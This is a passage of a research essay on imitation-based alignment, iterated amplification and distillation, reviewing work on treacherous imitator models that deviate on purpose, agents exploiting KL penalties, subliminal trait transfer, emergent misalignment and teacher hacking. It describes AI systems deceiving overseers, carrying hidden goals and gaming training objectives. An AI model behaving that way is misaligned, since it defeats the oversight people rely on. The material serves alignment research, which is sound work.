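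Suppose that answering one question takes 10,000 calls to copies of the overseer. Each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corruption, and a single corrupted call spoils the final answer. The chance that every call is sound is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

About 63% of answers therefore fail, although each call is sound 99.99% of the time.

The problem could also appear quite suddenly. If each person asks ten sub-questions, the model from the first round stands in for one person, and the models from the next four rounds stand in for 11, 111, 1,111 and 11,111. At the same rate of corruption, their answers fail 0.01%, 0.11%, 1.1%, 10.5% and 67% of the time. Developers who tested the third model would find about 99 good answers in 100 and might reasonably decide to continue. To keep failures below 1% with 10,000 calls, they would need to reduce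 the chance of corruption per call to about one in a million.

This calculation assumes that calls fail independently and that nobody notices the failures. If only a few unusual questions cause corruption, they may corrupt many calls while most answers are fine. Sending each call to three copies and taking the majority answer would cut the failure rate from 63% to about 0.03%, but only if the copies don't share a weakness.

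An exact imitator of the tree would fail as often as the tree does, because likelihood training trains it to reproduce corrupted answers along with the rest. But attacks should come only from outsiders or arise by chance, unless the overseers themselves search for high-scoring answers.

### How much an overseer should see

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A *high-bandwidth* overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on a question and reads as much of the material as they can. A *low-bandwidth* overseer reads only short messages from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else along unread. Christiano guessed that a set of $10^8$ possible messages would probably be safe and one of $10^{30}$ probably unsafe. Saunders estimates that these sizes correspond roughly to messages of two and seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The hope, stated more formally in *universality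 and security amplification*, is that the simplest attack is more complex than any message an overseer has to read.

If the set of possible messages is small enough, developers could test the overseer on all of them, so none would have to be unfamiliar. At a minute each, $10^8$ messages would take about 830 person-years of work, which is expensive but possible. Saunders points out that developers could then replace the overseer with a lookup table of the recorded responses. So anyone who doubts that a large network of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

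As with meta-execution, this approach loses any knowledge that depends on seeing the whole task. People can recognise a cat at a glance, but probably not from a handful of pixels. Christiano described a game in which two debaters argue about what is in a picture. One might point to the cat's ears, then to the angle between two lines, and finally to a single pixel, which a judge can check. After three rounds of this game, he believed that an honest debater could win quite easily and that amplification could therefore classify the image. That is a reason for optimism, but the process is very different from human vision.

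Saunders concludes that an AI trained this way wouldn't really learn from people how to reason. People would first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, and the AI would learn those steps. Some ways of splitting a question are dangerous. An overseer might divide "What action does the user want me to take?" into finding the user's values and finding the best action according to them. The resulting action would be optimised for an approximate model of those values and could be misaligned.

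Much of imitation's appeal is that a copy of a person should have a person's common sense. High-bandwidth overseers keep more of that common sense but are easier to corrupt. After working through the two cases, Saunders was more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work. He still saw a possible use for high-bandwidth overseers on limited tasks for a limited time. The arithmetic above supports keeping their trees of calls small, since a tree of 100 calls would fail only about 1% of the time.

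### An imitator that asks for help

When nobody has demonstrated what to do, an imitator could ask the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that asks whenever its leading explanations of the demonstrator predict different actions. Earlier theory had assumed that the learner's environment restarts, which allows a fresh start after a mistake, but this imitator has to learn without restarts.

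It keeps a large set of models of the demonstrator, and gives more weight to models that predict the demonstrator's actions well. It takes a model seriously if the model has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action $a$, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any of these top models gives, and takes the action with that probability. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder, $\theta$, is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to act instead:

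$$p(a) = \min_{m \,\in\, \text{top models}} m(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

Here is how this would work for the overseer who gives the flawed answer, C, once in 1,000 answers.

| | A | B | C | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 | |
| Slightly wrong model | 0.65 | 0.349 | 0.001 | |
| Treacherous model | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Imitator using the first two | 0.65 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
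| Imitator using all three | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The treacherous model may have predicted the overseer perfectly until now, as a deceptive imitator would. If it now predicts C, the only effect is that the imitator asks the overseer. As long as the true model is among the top models, the imitator acting alone is no more likely to give C than the overseer is. Including the times it asks, the chance of C on any one question is at most twice the overseer's.

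Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a toy version of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients, who leave if the recommendations don't suit them. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the agent. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 would involve a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

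Their theorems cover far more complicated demonstrators. Let $w$ be the starting weight of the true model and $|A|$ the number of possible actions. The true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The chance of asking falls towards zero over time, because the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all steps is at most

$$s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

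The main result is about bad events. Suppose an event would have probability $p$ over $t$ steps if the demonstrator did everything. The probability that it happens with the imitator in charge, while the true model stays among the top models, is at most about

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln \dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}\right)^3}$$

if one leaves out a smaller correction. This shrinks towards zero as $p$ does, so anything the demonstrator was extremely unlikely to cause remains unlikely. The theorem doesn't assume any limit on how bad an event can be.

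The proof assumes that one of the models is exactly right, which is often unrealistic, according to the paper. It also requires developers to set $\alpha$ well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. The demonstrator must be available whenever the imitator asks, and both the demonstrator and the environment must respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it.

The bounds are also extremely loose. If the toy models start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, although the imitator needed only a few hundred questions. Even with two possible actions, half the starting weight on the true model, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 steps, the bound on a bad event falls below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-460}$. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as a proof that this kind of safety is possible. The guarantee is much stronger for anything the demonstrator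 would never do, because the true model gives it zero probability. But the method protects only against the imitator's mistakes, and a person asked about an unprecedented situation may also answer badly.

### How many questions it would take

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum discussion of the work, Christiano asked how often such an imitator would need help. He imagined $N$ equally plausible models, only one of them right. On each of $N$ decisions, a different bad model makes a false prediction while the others are correct. The imitator can't follow the majority, because on one unknown decision all the bad models agree on a catastrophic action, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to one over the true model's starting weight, which could be extremely small.

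Cohen thought the example was unrealistic as a starting point. Most wrong models would fail almost at once, so early observations would cut the field by half or more each time. The difficulty would come later, from models that could predict the overseer perfectly but deviate on purpose. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm for overseers who always give the same answer to the same question. If malign models have total weight $\epsilon$ and the true model has weight $\delta$, it needs roughly

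$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

questions. With a malign weight of one in 1,000 and a true weight of one in a million, that is about 1,010.

Christiano agreed that this settled the question for overseers of that kind, but he thought $\epsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more. If it takes a trillion bits to describe a model, the honest one could easily be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. At a billion questions a second, $2^{100}$ questions would take about 40 trillion years. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model would be shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute both what the overseer would do and when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. This is close to their dispute about the Solomonoff prior, which they also left unresolved.

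Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would deviate. Cohen expected many of them to deviate at the same important moments, so that one question would expose them all. As a group, they would gain by deviating at different times and using up the overseer's patience, but no single model would have a reason to volunteer. Christiano answered that if competent treacherous models greatly outnumbered the available questions, some valuable opportunities would have to go unguarded, and the models would find them.

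Amplification makes the requirements stricter. If the imitator can be up to 1% more likely than the overseer to do something catastrophic on each call, 10,000 calls could multiply the probability of a bad sequence by as much as $10^{43}$. With an excess of 0.01% per call, the factor is only 2.7. Christiano thought the number of questions had to grow at least in proportion to one over the permitted excess, which in this case means at least on the order of 10,000. Cohen believed his approach could provide such a guarantee but hadn't proved it.

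This approach also has practical problems. Christiano noted that efficient learning algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running many could take much more computation. He also asked whether it is always safe to wait for an answer, since many systems might stop at the same moment. Another commenter thought most of the danger came from differences between ordinary neural-network training and ideal Bayesian learning. That seems the most serious limitation for current models, which don't supply a list of alternative hypotheses to compare.

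### Keeping a reward-seeking agent close to an imitator

Developers often train an imitator further for reward while penalising KL divergence from its original behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues explain why this can fail in new situations even if the imitator learned from a perfectly trustworthy person. A good Bayesian imitator is uncertain what the person would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. An agent seeking reward can exploit that.

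An agent can be close to an imitator that closely copies a person without being close to that person. Suppose the person would never give answer C, but an uncertain imitator gives it 1% of the time. The divergence from person to imitator is 0.01 nats. An agent that also gives C 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

The main theorem concerns events that have never happened. If there has been no earthquake yet, adding the rule "after the first earthquake, do whatever maximises reward" to any model of a person doesn't change how well it fits the data. The original model can get more weight only because it is simpler. If the extra rule takes 50 bits to describe, the imitator must give the modified models about $2^{-50}$ as much weight as the originals. The total divergence from the imitator of an agent that follows the rule is then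 at most about 35 nats, however long the agent runs. A limit of 0.05 nats per word would allow that much divergence after about 700 words.

More demonstrations don't help much. They rule out exceptions tied to events that have already happened, but other simple events have yet to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

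In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent, starting from Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, and penalised it for diverging from the original model's predictions. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. The researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. It supports the claim that an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty, but it doesn't show that policies earning nearly maximal reward are simple, which the theoretical argument also requires. The researchers also say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

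One commenter online objected that if an agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, an imitator can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that rewards may generalise further. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This reply is convincing for tasks with clear results, but the objection is stronger where success depends on ordinary good conduct, because an imitator may have seen plenty of that. Another suggestion was to apply the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to single words, since a summary may reveal strange behaviour that looks normal word by word.

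Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the starting point instead, which changes the principle from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". If any top model gives an action zero probability, so does this imitator, and a finite limit on KL divergence then prevents the agent from taking it. In theory this blocks the earthquake strategy as long as the true model is among the top models, but the method requires too much computation to run without approximations.

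## Whether distillation passes on or creates hidden flaws

A student can match its teacher on every training question and still pick up a flaw that nobody meant to teach. In iterated amplification, the student then helps the next overseer write answers, so the flaw may reach the next student too. Suppose each round of distillation adds a flaw to 0.1% of a model's answers, and a fraction $r$ of the existing flaws survives the round. The share of flawed answers then settles at

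$$\frac{0.1\%}{1-r}$$

which is 0.2% if half the flaws survive and 1% if nine-tenths do. If all of them survive, the share grows by a tenth of a percentage point every round. If $r$ is above 1, because flawed helpers lead overseers into further errors, it grows faster and faster. Experiments on language models now give some idea of what passes from teacher to student and how long it lasts.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

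In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called *subliminal learning*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The researchers told the teacher to love owls in its *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. They then had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any reply that mentioned the trait or broke the required format. The student started as a copy of the same model without the instruction. After training on 10,000 of the remaining replies, it preferred owls too. Cloud's team also found that students of misaligned teachers became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning.

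Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. With a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share of the student's replies naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under Qwen's default system prompt. It reached 97.9% when training and testing both used a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. They trained these students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect weakened if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without the system prompt used in its training. Subliminal learning therefore looks like an unreliable way to pass on a trait. However, Cloud's team found it reliably in several OpenAI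 models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation. Telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its internal activity. The vector slightly changes which digits the model writes, and a student learns to write the same digits by learning a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. For four animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the vector to an ordinary model didn't produce the preference, and the student didn't learn it either.

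A trait can appear even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), models learned to predict lists of random numbers. The experimenters estimated which numbers would push a model towards naming a chosen animal, then left some of the other numbers out of the loss. This changed the model's stated favourite animal. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that developers can instil a trait by accident when they choose which data to keep.

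### Why the starting model matters

Cloud's team also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough imitation step on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss the teacher trained on. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises this theorem.

The core of the argument is short. Suppose that one small training step on text about owls changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on number questions respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs on those questions then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

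$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its number lists. Since $\Delta$ was the direction that reduced the loss on owls, a small step that overlaps with it also reduces the student's loss on owls.

For example, suppose raising either of two weights makes a model like owls more, and raising the first also makes it write more sevens. Training on owls raises both, so the teacher writes more sevens. The student learns to copy the sevens by raising the first weight, and ends up liking owls a little more. In a student with a different starting point, a weight unrelated to owls might control the sevens. This fits the experiments, in which transfer through numbers works mainly between copies of the same model or closely matched ones. According to *Subliminal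 Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), even shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the signal.

The theorem covers one small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing about a full training run once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tested longer training on images of handwritten digits and concluded that the overlap can last and contributes to the transfer.

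The models in iterated amplification could easily share a starting point, since the obvious way to train the next model is to update the one already helping the overseer. But a person writes the final answer, which might disrupt a signal that depends on exact wording.

### A disposition carried by correct answers

Few developers distil models on lists of numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) came closer to ordinary practice by training students on correct answers to science and reasoning questions. The students came from different model families than their teachers.

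Tang and Yen made two opposed teachers from the same model, Qwen3-32B. Both trained on 22 short scenarios about decisions, such as what to do when a change carries a 2% chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed. A control teacher trained on equally short sentences about things like the order of a list. Tang and Yen then tested all three teachers on scenarios in which an AI manager must choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm 56% of the time, the harm-accepting teacher 25%, and the control 49%, close to the original model's 51%.

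The teachers then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher could answer correctly, so each student was trained on the same questions with correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

| Student | Before distillation | After harm-accepting teacher | After original model | After harm-avoiding teacher |
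|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Ministral-8B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 34% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24% | 28% | 45% | 52% |

In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two students listed similar costs and benefits, but the student whose teacher accepted harm chose the faster routes, while the other kept the safe ones.

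The difference between the two teachers' students is large, and it persisted when Tang and Yen retrained two of the student models with different random seeds. But two of the three students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm slightly more often than before distillation, so that teacher mostly cancelled an improvement that the original model would have produced. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite students of the two Mistral teachers scored almost the same. On separate tests of whether students refuse harmful requests, the choice of teacher made no consistent difference.

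For about 2% of the words and word fragments in the answers, the opposing teacher would have chosen something else, often an ordinary word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these out of training closed 28% of the gap between the two kinds of student for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out the same number at random. Tang and Yen also had a third model paraphrase every answer. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often, whichever model did the paraphrasing. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to having a person rewrite what the helpers said, and it suggests that rewriting won't reliably remove a disposition. A person who reworks the reasoning as well as the wording might do better.

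On-policy distillation can also pass on flaws. Tang and Yen had students write their own answers while the teachers supplied only probabilities. The Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 28.4% of the time with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment passed to students more strongly this way than through training on the teacher's text. The data affected how much misalignment a student picked up. Students were most likely to misbehave on the kind of task on which their teacher was misaligned, such as giving advice, even if the topic was different.

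Tang and Yen tried to repair two of the students after distillation. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's students from 31% to 39% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28% to 66% for Granite. But the same training took the original model's students to 52% and 73%, so a difference remained. Ordinary supervised training on a safety dataset lowered harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's students to 3% or 4%. Repairs to the student may be incomplete, so the teacher is worth checking before distillation.

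### Narrow flaws that spread

In the experiments so far, the teacher already had the trait. Students can also generalise a narrow flaw in the training answers into a much broader one. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way may endorse rule by AI or extremist politics. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

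Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they created 6,000 requests with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. They trained models on these answers and tested them on 44 general questions. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, but training on correct answers didn't. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

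Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This is a concern for amplification, because a capable overseer's mistakes are more likely to be subtle. But the amount of misalignment depended on the fraction of wrong answers in the data, and most of a reasonable overseer's answers should be right. Wang and colleagues also found that training on natural human text caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

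An answer's context affects what a model learns from it. Betley's team found that insecure code caused less misalignment when the training examples presented it as educational. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method. They added a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, then removed it when testing the model. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it showed much less misalignment elsewhere. They suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less.

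A dataset of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had caused some misalignment although it contained nothing harmful, and the method worked there too. It also showed early promise against subliminal learning. But a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in a model treated this way, so the method may partly hide the problem.

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, became more active after training on wrong answers. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open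 models, and strengthening a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The web documents most closely associated with these features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

This helps explain why training a model to match the data doesn't determine how it behaves elsewhere, which depends on how it generalises. An assistant that is careless about security and a villain who wants to cause harm might both write the same insecure code.

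These experiments show that a model can become harmful in ways that its developers didn't intend and its training answers didn't demonstrate, so it is too optimistic to say that the worst outcome is a clumsy copy. They don't show that training produced a learned optimiser. A steering vector is a fixed shift in a model's activity and involves no search. A model with a toxic persona may write out a villain's plans, but it could be simulating the villain's planning, and the experiments didn't test whether the model searches internally for ways to achieve a goal of its own.

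Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to reverse when developers notice it. Wang and colleagues eliminated it in the insecure-code model with about 200 harmless examples. Askin and colleagues restored good behaviour with an aligned teacher, or with aligned data from almost any subject or task they tried.

### Flaws that distillation leaves behind

Distillation can also remove hidden abilities. Developers sometimes try to make a model *unlearn* a dangerous ability, but the usual methods mostly hide it, and a few steps of further training bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs until the divergence was close to zero. When they taught both models Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster,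 which showed that it had kept some of an ability that its outputs no longer revealed. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model.

The same approach worked when the teacher was a model whose Korean ability had been suppressed but not removed. The student learned to copy the teacher's behaviour without acquiring most of the suppressed ability. Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one with random noise and repairing it by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation.

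The result may be relevant to deceptive imitators. If a hidden goal never affects a model's answers during distillation, a student that starts from random weights cannot learn it from them, but a student that starts from the old model's weights could keep it. Lee and colleagues tested abilities rather than goals, and a goal that affects the answers even slightly might still pass to the student, as the harm-accepting disposition did. The result is still a reason to prefer a fresh network each round, if developers can afford to train one.

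### What lasts over many rounds

Vo and colleagues measured how long a subliminal trait survives repeated distillation. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then ran ten rounds of distillation from each. Every student was a fresh copy of the original Qwen model and learned only from its predecessor's lists of numbers. In reply to questions about choosing an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 replies. After the first round, $r$ averaged about 0.9. This may overstate how well such traits usually persist, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for producing many usable lists.

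The trait faded more slowly inside the models than in their replies. After ten rounds, an internal measure of it was still at 57.5% of the teachers' level, and extending the best-fitting curve to a hundred rounds gives 45%. Without the usual system prompt, students from the tenth round never mentioned owls, but the internal trace remained. Taking the average difference in internal activity between one of these students and the original model, and adding it to the original's activity, made the original mention owls even with no system prompt. A test of behaviour alone could therefore wrongly suggest that a trait had gone.

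*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* studied traits that were visible in the training text, including sycophancy and misanthropy. When each round of finetuning started from the original model, traits usually faded or held steady, though with enough data one trait lasted at least 20 rounds. In tests on free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and the writing generally became less coherent as it did. Traits often grew when each round continued from the previous round's weights and trained the model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. This growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original model.

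*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* is more worrying, because the training it describes is a form of imitation and the teacher resembles an amplified overseer. The teacher is the current model given a harmless remark that the student doesn't see, and each student becomes the next teacher. The training used 20 harmful requests that the models had refused or answered safely. Qwen3 14B's compliance rate on 440 new harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% with the remark "Excellent", and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94%. The remark didn't make the original models more compliant, so the change built up during training. The problem was worse in larger models.

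These figures are close to the peak, because the researchers reported the stage of training that scored worst for safety. Specially selected harmless questions raised Qwen's compliance to 83%, while randomly chosen ones didn't cause the problem. Each round also started from the previous round's weights. Together with the results on restarting, this suggests that developers should begin each round from the original model or a new network, though neither would remove a disposition still present in the overseer's answers.

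None of these experiments let a person correct the previous model's answers before the next model learned from them. An amplified overseer could make such corrections, which should lower $r$ for flaws that people can recognise, but this wouldn't help with a preference for owls hidden in a list of numbers.

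## Whether the copying objective can itself be gamed

Likelihood training on a fixed dataset leaves a model little to game. The overseer has already written the answers, so the model can't lower its penalty by influencing anyone. This stops being true when the model's outputs help determine the situations in which training scores it, for example when a student writes a construction schedule and a teacher then scores every step.

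A little calculus separates the two cases. Let $x$ be a situation together with the overseer's response to it, $D_\theta(x)$ the probability that it comes up in training, and $\ell_\theta(x)$ the model's penalty there. If changing the weights $\theta$ also changes which situations come up, the slope of the average penalty has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_\theta}\left[\ell_\theta(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_\theta}\left[\ell_\theta(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log D_\theta(x)\right]$$

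Updating on the first part makes the model better at the situations it meets. Updating on the second part makes situations with a low penalty more common, and so rewards outputs for their consequences. The second part is zero on a fixed dataset but usually not in other designs, although developers often leave it out of the update.

### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

Even on a fixed dataset, a student can become a worse model as it learns to copy its teacher more closely. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, use the term *teacher hacking* for cases where a student keeps getting closer to an imperfect teacher while moving away from the target that the teacher stands in for. Suppose a trusted overseer gives a flawed answer 0.1% of the time, but the teacher standing in for it gives that answer 10% of the time. A student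 that starts at 1.4% already matches the overseer better than the teacher does. As the student learns to match the teacher, its divergence from the teacher falls from 0.11 nats to zero, while its divergence from the overseer rises from 0.01 to 0.10.

Developers can't normally measure the second distance, because they don't have the true distribution. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore set up an artificial case in which a known "oracle" model serves as the true distribution. They trained a teacher on the oracle's answers to real prompts. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers, using the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. This let them track the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle.

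When trained on a fixed set of teacher answers, the student at first got closer to both the teacher and the oracle. After many passes through the data, it was still getting closer to the teacher but moving away from the oracle. Ordinary overfitting doesn't fully describe this, since the student kept getting closer to the teacher even on prompts outside the training set.

Hacking didn't occur when either the teacher or the student wrote fresh answers for each batch, or when training stopped after one to three passes. When the number of teacher answers was fixed, spreading them over only a half or a fifth of the prompts made the hacking worse, though it hardly changed the training loss or the distance from the teacher. Collecting two or three answers to every prompt reduced the hacking. Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh data, the distance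 from the teacher fell along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and hacking coincided with a departure from that line.

This involves less cunning than the word "hacking" suggests, because the student influences nothing. The remedies are simple, but they may be expensive in iterated amplification, where a person with a team of assistants writes each answer, so developers will be tempted to reuse a small set many times. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* that storing and reusing a teacher's feedback makes the mistakes in it persist. Their method uses the problems that the teacher solved as a guide to what the student can learn from the rest, and it improved on a baseline by up to 2.7 percentage points.

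### Scoring a student on its own text

Like DAgger, on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own text, is attractive because the student gets help with its own mistakes. To test whether a teacher can provide such help, Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, had a strong translation model finish sentences that a weaker one had begun. On a standard measure of translation quality, the weak model scored 28.6 alone, the strong one scored 33.8 alone, and the joint translations scored 31.4.

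The method also takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. Distillation brought a student to 74.4% on a set of competition maths problems in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours. The company, which makes tools for training models, recommends minimising reverse KL and calls it "unhackable", meaning that low KL always corresponds to behaviour that is probable and desirable by the teacher's standard.

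However, minimising reverse KL on the student's own text is a form of reinforcement learning. Writing $O$ for the teacher,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, O) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(a \mid q) - \log O(a \mid q)\right] = -\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta}\left[\log O(a \mid q)\right] + H(p_\theta)\Big)$$

where $H(p_\theta)$ is the *entropy*, or unpredictability, of the student's answers. Making the left side small means making the bracket on the right large. The first term in the bracket has the same form as the approval objective, with the teacher's log-probability in place of the overseer's rating. The entropy term stops the student from always giving the teacher's favourite answer. With both terms, the best possible student is an exact copy.

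The claim that reverse KL can't be hacked has some merit, because an answer gets no credit for being persuasive. An overseer who is fooled by C rates it highest but writes it only once in 1,000 answers, which gives it a log-probability of −6.9, against −0.4 for A.

The weakness is that the teacher scores each word given the preceding text, which the student wrote. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks the melting. The teacher penalises the phrases that lead to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the text before it.

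### Agreement through repetition

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more serious version of this in *Mismatch Matters*. Their student models increasingly fell into loops, in one case writing "I hope it is correct" 149 times. On a fixed set of maths prompts, the share of responses with such loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards.

The teacher's feedback did little to stop a loop once it had started. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues took repeated passages from the students' responses and varied how many times each passage appeared before the same continuation. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, though this figure doesn't measure the change over training. When the teacher continued the students' loops, always choosing its most likely next word, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

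In one loop, the median divergence was only 0.0004 nats per word. If a student wrote 100 ordinary words that each diverged from the teacher by 0.1 nats, then added 900 words of repetition at 0.0004 nats each, its average divergence would fall from 0.1 to about 0.01, though the response would have become useless.

A student that can't match its teacher might even do best by looping. Suppose that when it tries to write a 1,000-word answer, it diverges from the teacher by 0.1 nats per word, or 100 nats in total. Suppose also that the teacher would start the loop only once in a billion answers. A student that always loops diverges by about 21 nats for starting the loop and less than one for continuing it, so it scores much better on reverse KL over the whole answer than if it had tried to answer. Christiano's robot, which imitated a person best by always knocking over the blocks, had the same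 problem.

The incentive to loop comes from the second part of the slope, because the first word of a loop would get credit for the agreement that follows. But Thinking Machines Lab scores each word only on its own divergence, after finding that counting later words didn't improve results. Fu, Huang and colleagues ask what on-policy distillation optimises when it scores single words instead of whole answers. Yu and colleagues also scored single words, so the loops in their students must have spread in some other way.

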